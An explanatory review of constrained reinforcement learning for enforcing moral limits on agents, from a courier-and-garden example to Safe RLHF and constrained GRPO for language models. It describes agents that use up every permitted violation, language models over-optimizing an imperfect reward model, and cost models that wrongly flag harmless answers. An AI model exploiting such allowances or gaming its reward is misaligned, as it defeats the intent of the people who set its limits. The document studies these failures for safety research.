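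A veto comes closer to forbidding trespass. Under the proportional veto core, which Alamdari and colleagues adapted for votes on policies, one objector among three residents can rule out the one-third of policies with the most trespassing. If the other two residents want their parcels as fast as possible, the courier then crosses the garden on two trips out of three. This hardly protects the objector if they own the garden. An owner's right to refuse doesn't depend on how many neighbours agree, so someone would have to set it as a constraint before the vote.

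## Can a limit on average cost express a moral prohibition?

An owner who bars couriers from a private garden usually means that none may ever enter, but a constraint with a 10% threshold permits some trespassing. In the garden example, the best feasible policy trespassed on exactly one trip in ten, because each trespass earned 4 more points than going round. The designer may have intended the 10% as a tolerance for mistakes, but an agent that maximises reward will use all of it.

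The limit also applies to an average over trips, so it doesn't protect any particular person. If one customer in ten lives behind the same garden, the agent can cross that garden on every trip to those customers and still comply.

### When the threshold is zero

A limit on average cost expresses a prohibition when the threshold is zero. Costs are never negative, so the average cost can be zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. But a designer could then replace the constraint with a large enough fixed penalty, which has the same effect.

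To see why, suppose the problem has finitely many states and actions, the learner finds the exact optimum, and at least one policy never breaks the rule. There are then finitely many deterministic policies, and one of them is optimal for any fixed penalty. For each deterministic policy that breaks the rule, divide the extra reward it earns over the best compliant policy by its expected cost. Any penalty above the largest of these ratios makes every rule-breaking policy worse than the best compliant one.

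For the shortcut through the garden, the ratio is 4. Suppose a narrow path beside the garden earns 2 points more than the road, but couriers who use it stumble into the garden 1% of the time. The ratio for this path is 2/0.01, so the penalty must exceed 200. Preventing rarer violations therefore requires larger penalties.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for systems whose actions have predictable effects, including those with continuous states. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Outside it, the agent must eventually fail. If there is an upper limit on how long that takes, then any large enough finite penalty for failure makes every optimal policy safe and at least as good as any other safe policy.

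The longer the delay before failure, the larger the penalty must be, because discounting shrinks later penalties. With γ = 0.9, a penalty that arrives 20 steps after the agent's last chance to avoid it is discounted to 12% of its original size. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a related argument. It treats unsafe states as permanent, gives the agent a fixed penalty at every step it spends in one, and calculates how large that penalty must be for an optimal policy always to choose safe actions.

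These results do not extend to thresholds above zero, as Massiani and colleagues show with an example much like the garden one. So a constraint can express something a fixed penalty cannot mainly when the designer accepts some violations, and a constraint that allows violations does not express a prohibition.

For a strict ban, the advantage of a constraint is practical, because designers don't have to guess the penalty. Massiani and colleagues concede that designers often cannot calculate the smallest penalty that would work. A huge penalty is harmless in theory, but it can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems. *ROSARL* (2023) proposes an algorithm that estimates, during training, the smallest penalty for which an optimal policy reaches unsafe states as rarely as possible. This aim makes sense even if no policy can avoid those states completely. A CMDP with a threshold of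 zero would then have no solution, and raising the threshold would again give the agent an allowance to use up.

### Good averages and bad episodes

When the threshold is above zero, it matters how violations are spread across episodes. Suppose couriers may trespass once per shift on average. A courier who trespasses once every shift meets this limit, and so does one who goes nine shifts without trespassing and then trespasses ten times in the tenth. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley argue in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) that ethical limits should apply to each episode separately, because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another.

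They trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game about gathering resources and fighting, under one of three rules:

- Do not kill passive creatures such as cows. They are easy food, but the agent can farm instead.
- Do not harvest more than eight units of wood per episode.
- Do not kill a hostile creature that is more than five tiles away.

The third rule turned out to be a poor test, since even agents without any constraint hardly ever broke it.

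Singh and colleagues compared four training methods. The first deducted 10 points for each violation, and some versions of it also ended the episode after one or several violations. The second varied the weight on this penalty. The third was the Lagrangian method, with a limit on the average number of violations per episode. The fourth gave the agent a budget of k violations for each episode and scored the episode as

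u(R, v) = R / (1 + e^(12(v − k − 0.5))) − v,

where R is the total game reward and v is the number of violations. With a budget of one and a reward of 34, an episode scores 34 if there are no violations, 32.9 if there is one, and −1.9 if there are two.

The fourth method scores each episode before averaging, so a clean episode cannot make up for a bad one. The Lagrangian method averages the violations first and compares the result with the limit. To train the budget agents with an ordinary algorithm, Singh and colleagues made the reward for each step equal to the change in u, so that these rewards add up to the episode's score. The agents' observations also included their running totals of reward and penalties.

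In each setting, three agents trained for a billion steps each. A separate program then counted violations in about 2,400 episodes per setting, without rewarding or stopping the agents. Under the rule against killing, agents without constraints earned an average reward of 37.1 and killed at least one passive creature in 95% of episodes. When Singh and colleagues plotted average reward against average violations, the four methods fell on the same curve. The table compares three settings with similar rewards.

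| Training method | Average reward | Episodes with any killing | Episodes with more than one | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed penalty with a weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The fixed-penalty agents look much worse than the others, which is unsurprising because they killed nearly twice as often on average. The other two groups are fairer to compare because they broke the rule at almost the same average rate (1.7 and 1.6 times per 1,000 steps). The budget agents killed more than once in an episode about a third as often as the Lagrangian agents. This difference is real but small in absolute terms, and the budget agents killed at least once in more of their episodes. Their budget still allowed one killing per episode,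 and they used that allowance in most episodes.

Singh and colleagues also checked whether the budget agents did better only because they could see their running totals. They gave the same information to agents trained on a weighted sum, and the worst episodes of these agents were still much like those of other weighted-sum agents. However, the closest of these control agents earned less reward than the budget agents (32.5), so the comparison is not direct.

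The gap was wider under the wood rule. At similar rewards, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the budget agents and 3.73 for the Lagrangian agents. The budget agents committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agents. The budget agents' two figures can't both describe a single set of episodes, because if 10% of episodes contained two or more violations, the worst tenth would average at least 2. Both can be right if they are averages over three training runs with very different results, and Singh and colleagues report that one run collapsed.

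When the aim was no killing at all, the choice of method hardly mattered. Agents with a budget of zero killed in practically no episodes and earned 30.9. Agents with a plain penalty of 10 points killed in about 1% of episodes and earned 31.8. This fits the theory that a large penalty can enforce a ban, although some killing remained because trained agents only approximate the optimum.

### Tail-risk limits, hard budgets and shields

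A designer can limit bad episodes directly with a chance constraint, which caps the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level. Another option is to limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen share of the worst episodes, as in the last column of the table. A chance constraint that lets 1% of a courier's shifts exceed one trespass treats a shift with two trespasses the same as one with twenty, but CVaR rises with the number of trespasses in the worst shifts.

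Chance constraints and limits on conditional value at risk (CVaR) both take many episodes to learn, because the agent gets most of its information from rare episodes. The worst 1% of 2,400 episodes, for example, is only 24. A chance constraint expresses a prohibition only if the cost level and the permitted probability of exceeding it are both zero. A limit on CVaR, which is the average cost over a chosen share of the worst episodes, does so only if the limit is zero, whatever the share.

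A hard budget limits the total cost of every episode. Sauté RL, a 2022 method from Sootla and colleagues, adds the remaining budget to the state and aims to keep each episode within budget with probability 1. This can make the agent very cautious. A courier that has used up its one trespass for the day must avoid even the narrow path with a 1% risk of stumbling, and if every route carries some risk, no policy can guarantee staying within budget. The limit also depends on what counts as an episode. Splitting an eight-hour shift into two four-hour episodes doubles the number of trespasses allowed.

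A shield is a program that blocks forbidden actions before the agent can take them, as the supervisor did in the Pac-Man experiments. It can work both during and after training, and it needs no penalty. But it must also block earlier moves that would leave the agent no way to comply, so its designers must know where the viability kernel ends. Massiani and colleagues note that finding such safe sets usually requires either detailed knowledge of the system or a lot of computation. If the designers are unsure where the boundary lies, they must either block some harmless actions or risk a violation.

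Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to both constraints and shields as a basis for ethics because somebody has to write the rules in advance, and the rules work poorly in ambiguous or changing situations. They also object that an agent that complies because of a shield has not acquired a lasting habit of good behaviour. They would rather train stable dispositions, such as honesty, partly by having agents learn from imperfect but well-behaved examples, and then test whether the dispositions last when the agent's incentives or partners change.

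This research agenda is untested, and its proposed design still puts a hard filter for non-negotiable rules in front of the learned policies. The courier's missing habit of staying out of the garden matters if the shield fails or someone removes it, but the garden's owner has little reason to care about it while the shield works.

### Ranked norms in MoralityGym

A prohibition may also conflict with other norms, and the agent then needs to know which takes priority. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 98 problems based on the trolley problem. In each, an agent on a grid must reach a goal while one or more trolleys threaten people, animals or robots. Depending on the problem, the agent can pull levers or push bystanders.

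The benchmark ranks norms in a "morality chain". Each norm receives a score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent's policy follows it on average, usually over 100 episodes. The overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher weight is

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β,

where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should count. With two norms and β = 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1. An improvement of one percentage point on the higher norm then adds 2 to the weighted sum, which is more than the lower norm can add in total.

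In one problem, a trolley will kill five people unless the agent acts. Diverting it kills three others, and pushing a bystander in front of it kills only the bystander. Suppose the chain ranks not harming anyone by a push above minimising deaths. Diverting the trolley scores 0.997, doing nothing scores 0.995, and pushing scores 0.004. The order is right, but the score is an average over episodes. An agent that pushes the bystander in one of 100 episodes and diverts the trolley in the rest scores 0.987, which looks almost perfect. Someone who regards the push as absolutely forbidden would also need to know the number of pushes.

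Rosen and colleagues tested a random agent and four learners. Two learners used constrained methods with a cost limit of zero: constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The other two used ordinary PPO, one with the task reward alone and one with a fixed penalty of 50 per unit of moral cost. The table summarises their scores over 14 combinations of problem type and morality chain.

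| Learner | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with fixed penalty | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Random actions | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| PPO, task reward only | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The fixed penalty performed best in all 14 combinations. PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random actions in 13 of them. A random agent sometimes pulls a lever by accident, while an agent that heads straight for its goal lets the trolley continue.

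The result may have been poor because the zero limit was often impossible to meet. In the problem with the bystander, somebody dies whatever the agent does, so the CMDP has no feasible policy. But an ever-rising multiplier should still have pushed the agent towards the least harmful option. In four of the combinations, PPO-Lagrangian scored exactly the same as PPO without any moral cost, which suggests that the constraint had no effect on what the agent learned. The two constrained learners also came from a different software library and had different settings from the other two.

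The results are therefore weak evidence against constraints in general, but they support the claim that a well-chosen penalty can enforce a strict priority. Massiani and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of simulated robots in which penalties also outperformed CPO. However, someone had to choose the penalty of 50, which Rosen and colleagues describe as expert shaping.

The learners that did best on the highest-ranked norms often did poorly on the lower ones. CPO and the penalised PPO, for example, nearly always protected humans but did little to protect the agent itself. This may be partly because the steep weights give the lower norms very little influence on training. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent tragic dilemmas, in which two conflicting norms are equally strong.

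### Does the agent have a moral standard at all?

All of this assumes that the cost measures something moral. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, question this using metanormative theory, a branch of philosophy that studies what moral, prudential and other standards have in common. They argue that we can sensibly call an agent's behaviour moral only if some moral standard applies to it. In reinforcement learning, the natural way to supply such a standard is a separate reward function for morality. A policy is then morally right if it maximises that function, just as it is prudent if it maximises the agent's ordinary reward.

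Policy orchestration fails this test. Its constraint reward R_C, which the agent infers from demonstrations, mixes game points with moral penalties. Under the weights Noothigattu and colleagues report, and ignoring discounting, a Pac-Man that clears the maze without eating a ghost scores about 0.33, one that loses immediately scores −0.23, and each ghost eaten subtracts 0.97. If R_C were a moral standard, losing the game instead of winning it would therefore be more than half as wrong as eating a ghost.

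Knoks and Slavkovik therefore see no principled basis for calling behaviour moral on the grounds that it follows R_C. They note that Noothigattu and colleagues seem to imply that π_C is an ethical policy but do not call it one. The method was also not specific to morality, since its designers meant it for laws and company guidelines too.

Ranking values, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do, works better because each value has its own reward function. An agent can then have several moral reasons for or against an action, whereas a single reward function reduces them to one number. But Knoks and Slavkovik object that the ranking is fixed, while the importance of a moral reason varies with circumstances. They also object to treating the agent's own task as a moral value. If a courier ranked safety first, deliveries second and privacy third, it would cross gardens whenever this helped it deliver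 more parcels safely.

By the same test, a CMDP does better than policy orchestration because it keeps the cost function separate from the reward. But if the threshold is above zero, the agent will usually choose a policy that is worse, as measured by the cost function, than the best one available.

But the test concerns only the structure of the rewards, so a separate function can still have terrible content. Knoks and Slavkovik credit Abel and colleagues with an early design that has a "true ethical utility function". In one of its two possible worlds, that function gives 3 points for killing three people. This moral theory passes the test, though Knoks and Slavkovik call it very odd.

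An engineer might reply that compliance is enough. The owner of the garden wants the courier to stay out and does not care whether the number that keeps it out is purely moral. π_C ate only three ghosts in 100 games, and counting them requires no theory of morality. Knoks and Slavkovik acknowledge that when researchers start from a given set of norms, compliance provides a clear criterion for calling behaviour moral. They also say that their own test should not be decisive.

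This reply is convincing as long as someone has stated the norm and the agent stays in the environment where its designers tested it. In other environments, the mixture in R_C can be a problem for the engineer too. In the original maze, nothing Pac-Man could gain under R_C outweighed the penalty for eating a ghost. But in a larger maze, Pac-Man might have more than about 240 dots left and be able to survive and win only by eating a ghost. The remaining dots and the victory would then outweigh the penalty, again ignoring discounting, and a policy trained on R_C in that maze would learn to eat the ghost.

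A fixed penalty on ghosts alone could fail in the same way, because a larger maze offers more reward. A separate cost with a threshold of zero would set the same limit in every maze, and the Lagrangian method could raise the penalty as high as the new maze required.

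## Does the method carry over to language models?

A program can count the ghosts that Pac-Man eats, but no simple program can tell whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Researchers who apply constraints to language models therefore train a second model to rate the answers, so the limit depends on that model's ratings.

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model is the policy, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. People compare pairs of answers, and a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from the comparisons to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. A penalty, equal to a fixed weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, limits how far the language model moves from that starting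 point.

### Safe RLHF

Suppose someone asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed reply is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so a rater who must name one better answer has to weigh the two qualities privately. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the questions, in what was the first full constrained version of RLHF:

1. Crowd workers label each answer safe or harmful after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm.
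2. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model C learns from the harm rankings and the labels. The labels supply what rankings cannot, a zero point, with harmful answers meant to score above it and safe ones below.
3. The Lagrangian method trains the language model to maximise the average of R while keeping the average of C at or below a threshold d.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023, in three rounds, each with new answers, labels, reward model and cost model. From the second round, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that succeeded to the training set. Crowd workers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. On the usual Elo scale, the human ratings imply that people would prefer the final model's answer to the original's about 89% of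 the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

The new prompts and labels must have contributed to this, so the constraint can't explain all of it. Two comparisons give more specific evidence of its effect. When raters gave a single overall preference, training improved helpfulness but reduced harm much less. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and GPT-4 judged that even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

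### A fixed multiplier can work here

In the garden example, no fixed penalty produced a trespass rate of 10%. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model makes that rate possible, because the best policy becomes random. Suppose β = 1 and the courier initially takes the shortcut on half its trips. For a fixed λ, the best policy then takes the shortcut with odds of e^(4−λ) to 1. It trespasses on 12% of trips at λ = 6, 10% at λ ≈ 6.2, and 5% at λ = 7.

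*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to avoid retraining the language model. Since the average cost falls steadily as λ rises, a binary search on a small set of prompts finds the λ that meets the threshold. The system then writes several answers to each question and returns the one with the highest R − λC. With Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the threshold, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF still achieved the best balance of the methods compared.

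If the right fixed λ is enough in theory, some fixed weight should also have matched the adjustable multiplier in the 2023 experiments. The seven weights tested were far apart, so the experiments may have skipped the right one.

### When more reward makes answers worse

Constraints can also stop a model from over-optimizing its reward. A reward model only approximates what people want, and training too hard against it can lower the quality it is supposed to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of human raters.

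In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call the turning point a "proxy point" and use it as a threshold. They trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply's wording matched that of a human reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question.

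In the two most successful versions, the objective was to stay close to the starting model, and the scores became constraints. One version required each score to equal its proxy point, and the other required each score to be at least that high. Both beat ordinary training on a fixed mixture of the scores, and the equality version also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Raising or lowering its thresholds by 10% made the results worse. Maximising the scores under a cap worked less well, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

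"Quality" in this experiment was an average of other automatic measures, not a human rating. The method needs some access to the true objective to find the proxy points, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness. To apply it to harm, developers would have to keep asking people whether the answers were really getting safer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a baseline, with one reward model based on a language model.

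### Constrained GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer training method, creates a different difficulty for multipliers. The model answers the same prompt several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Using this average as the baseline saves developers from training another model to estimate future rewards. GRPO measures each answer's distance from the average in standard deviations. In February 2026, Girgis and colleagues added constraints to GRPO, using the indicator costs and normalised multipliers developed for video-game characters.

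The obvious approach is to combine reward and cost before normalising the total, but then whichever varies more can dominate even with a smaller weight. Suppose that within a group the reward has a standard deviation of 5 and the cost one of 0.5. With weights of 0.2 on the reward and 0.8 on the cost, the reward contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the differences between answers, and the cost contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The spreads also vary from prompt to prompt, so the same multiplier has a different effect on each.

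Constrained GRPO normalises the reward and each cost separately before applying the weights. In the example, the cost now counts four times as much as the reward. This change no longer reproduces the original constrained problem exactly, as Girgis and colleagues concede, but it makes training more stable.

They tested it in three settings:

- **A grid world.** The agent could step in lava, or let its battery run low, 1% of the time. With the combined signal, both rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there. With separate normalisation, they rose towards 1%. The researchers count this as a success because the agent uses its allowance, but someone who wanted to discourage a moral wrong would prefer the other agent.
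- **Driving.** A model with 3 billion parameters that processes images and text had to meet three safety rules in 99% of scenes. In real test scenes, separate normalisation raised the share in which the car stayed on drivable ground from 88.7% to 92.8%, still well short of the target.
- **School mathematics.** Language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters earned reward for short answers, under constraints on correctness and format. The largest gave correct answers 88.7% of the time with separate normalisation and 73.1% with the combined signal. An older Lagrangian method reached 89.1%.

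So the method does work on language models, but the only text-based test had no moral or safety limits.

An outside test, *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It turns 2,428 real visits to general practitioners into simulated consultations. The agent can ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist, and failing to refer a patient who needs it counts against the agent. Constrained GRPO did better than unconstrained training, but Chen and colleagues judge the result "far from clinically acceptable safety".

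### Learning without a reward or cost model

Safe RLHF trains a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes the memory and computation this requires and proposes an alternative based on direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

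*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSa, a method that uses neither scoring model. PreSa learns from recorded segments of behaviour that people have compared in pairs and individually labelled safe or unsafe. Training makes the preferred segments more probable, subject to a constraint that uses the policy itself as a classifier. The more probable a segment is under the policy, relative to a reference policy, the more it counts as safe. The average probability that this classification matches the human label must be at least δ, which a multiplier enforces.

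The method has no cost model for the policy to exploit, although the policy can still learn mistakes in the labels. Setting δ to 0.95 requires the policy's probabilities to agree well with the labels on recorded segments. It does not guarantee that the agent will act safely 95% of the time, least of all in situations that nobody recorded.

The tests used simulated robots and driving, not language models. PreSa produced safe policies more often than an adapted version of Safe RLHF, and did at least as well on safety as methods that were given the true costs. Gong and colleagues think Safe RLHF is better suited to chatbots, whose answers resemble single decisions, than to long tasks in which errors build up. That is a concern for language models that work as agents, because Dai and colleagues trained their models only on single exchanges.

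### When the cost model is wrong

The first cost model in Safe RLHF classified 95.62% of test answers correctly. Accuracy was about 85% in the next two rounds, which used harder prompts. Errors of this size matter more as the language model improves and gives fewer harmful answers. Suppose 2.45% of answers are harmful, and the cost model correctly classifies 86% of harmful answers and 86% of harmless ones. It will then flag about 16% of all answers as harmful, and nearly nine in ten of those will be harmless.

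*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports many such false alarms. The cost model flagged a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because it mentioned picking locks. The cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 answers by a Safe RLHF model as safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with innocent ones that sound dangerous, it scored 0.07, compared with 0.89 for human judgement. These results are so much worse than the accuracy Dai and colleagues measured that the two groups may have used different cut-offs as well as different prompts.

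Pandit and colleagues also blame the rankings for the false alarms. They argue that because five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels, the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero just because other answers are safer. The formula Dai and colleagues published does not have this imbalance, because it counts both answers' labels again in every comparison. If the scores could take any value, training on that formula would not leave a safe answer's score above zero. This explanation is therefore doubtful, though the false alarms are still evidence against the cost model.

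To fix this, they train the cost model as a classifier on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, without rankings, and apply a fixed penalty only while the average cost exceeds the threshold. In 1,172 human comparisons with Safe RLHF, their model scored 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half. Their method changed both the cost model and the penalty, so this comparison doesn't show which change helped.

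Missed harms are again more dangerous than false alarms, because training can push the language model toward harmful answers that the cost model fails to flag. Collecting fresh labels each round, as Safe RLHF does, can correct some of these errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes using several reward models instead of one, and developers could try the same with cost models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking the finished system with new human judgements and hostile prompts, regardless of its learned score.

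Research on constraints often lacks such independent checks. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still used the cost model released with Safe RLHF as its measure of harm when training a language model with only 70 million parameters. Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model to judge their models' answers. When they used GPT-4o-mini instead, changing λ hardly affected the ratings. They attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. Another possible explanation is that λ changed the learned scores more than the actual harm.

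### Rare but severe answers

Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost at or below zero. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. An average limit of zero rules out harmful answers only if costs are never negative. Here safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and ten harmful ones have a cost of 9, the average is exactly zero, which meets the limit.

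Even a strict limit on the average cost can let harmful answers through. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues set Safe RLHF's limit at −10, and the cost model still classified 7% of the answers as harmful. They propose constraining the whole distribution of costs by comparing the trained model with its starting model at each percentile. The designer can give the highest costs extra weight, for example by counting only the answers with the highest costs (CVaR). On Qwen2.5-3B, the CVaR version raised the share of safe answers from 93% to 97% but made the answers somewhat less helpful.

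That comparison again used the cost model from training as the judge. On HarmBench, a separate set of hostile prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. A version that increased the weight more gradually did better, with 30.4% of cases rated less harmful and 20.7% more harmful.

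Another weakness of the constraint is that it adds up the improvements over the starting model without subtracting for percentiles that get worse. With equal weights and a required improvement of 10, lowering the harm scores of the mildest 99% of answers by 11 is enough, even if the worst 1% become more harmful. The guarantee for severe answers therefore holds only if no percentile gets worse, as the researchers acknowledge.

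Other work also focuses on the worst cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RLHF that maximises the average score of the lowest-scoring share of answers to each prompt. *SafeDojo* (2026), which adapts Constrained GRPO to robots that follow spoken or written instructions, applies its budget to the highest predicted costs. Pandit and colleagues instead keep a limit on the average because they expect a limit on every answer to make training brittle.

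### Many harms in one number

Safe RLHF reduces its 14 categories of harm to a single label and a single cost. An insult and a recipe for poison then differ only in degree, and the model can make up for more of one with less of the other. The crowd workers' rankings determine how much of one offsets the other. Their agreement on safety was only 66.53%, although that was higher than the 61.65% for a single overall preference.

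Giving each harm its own cost and threshold would prevent this trade. Dai and colleagues planned to add more categories, and Constrained GRPO can handle several costs at once. Separate thresholds matter in the medical benchmark, whose test set has 201 patients who need a specialist and 284 whom a general practitioner can treat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 77.1% of the necessary referrals and referred 13.4% of the patients who didn't need a specialist. Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3% and referred 71.8%.

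Claude made fewer errors than Kimi overall (about 193 versus about 285), but it failed to refer more patients who needed a specialist (about 155 versus about 81). Counting every mistake equally therefore makes Claude look safer despite its missed referrals. With separate cost functions for the two kinds of error, a designer could set a much lower limit for missed referrals than for unnecessary ones, though someone with medical knowledge would still have to choose both limits.
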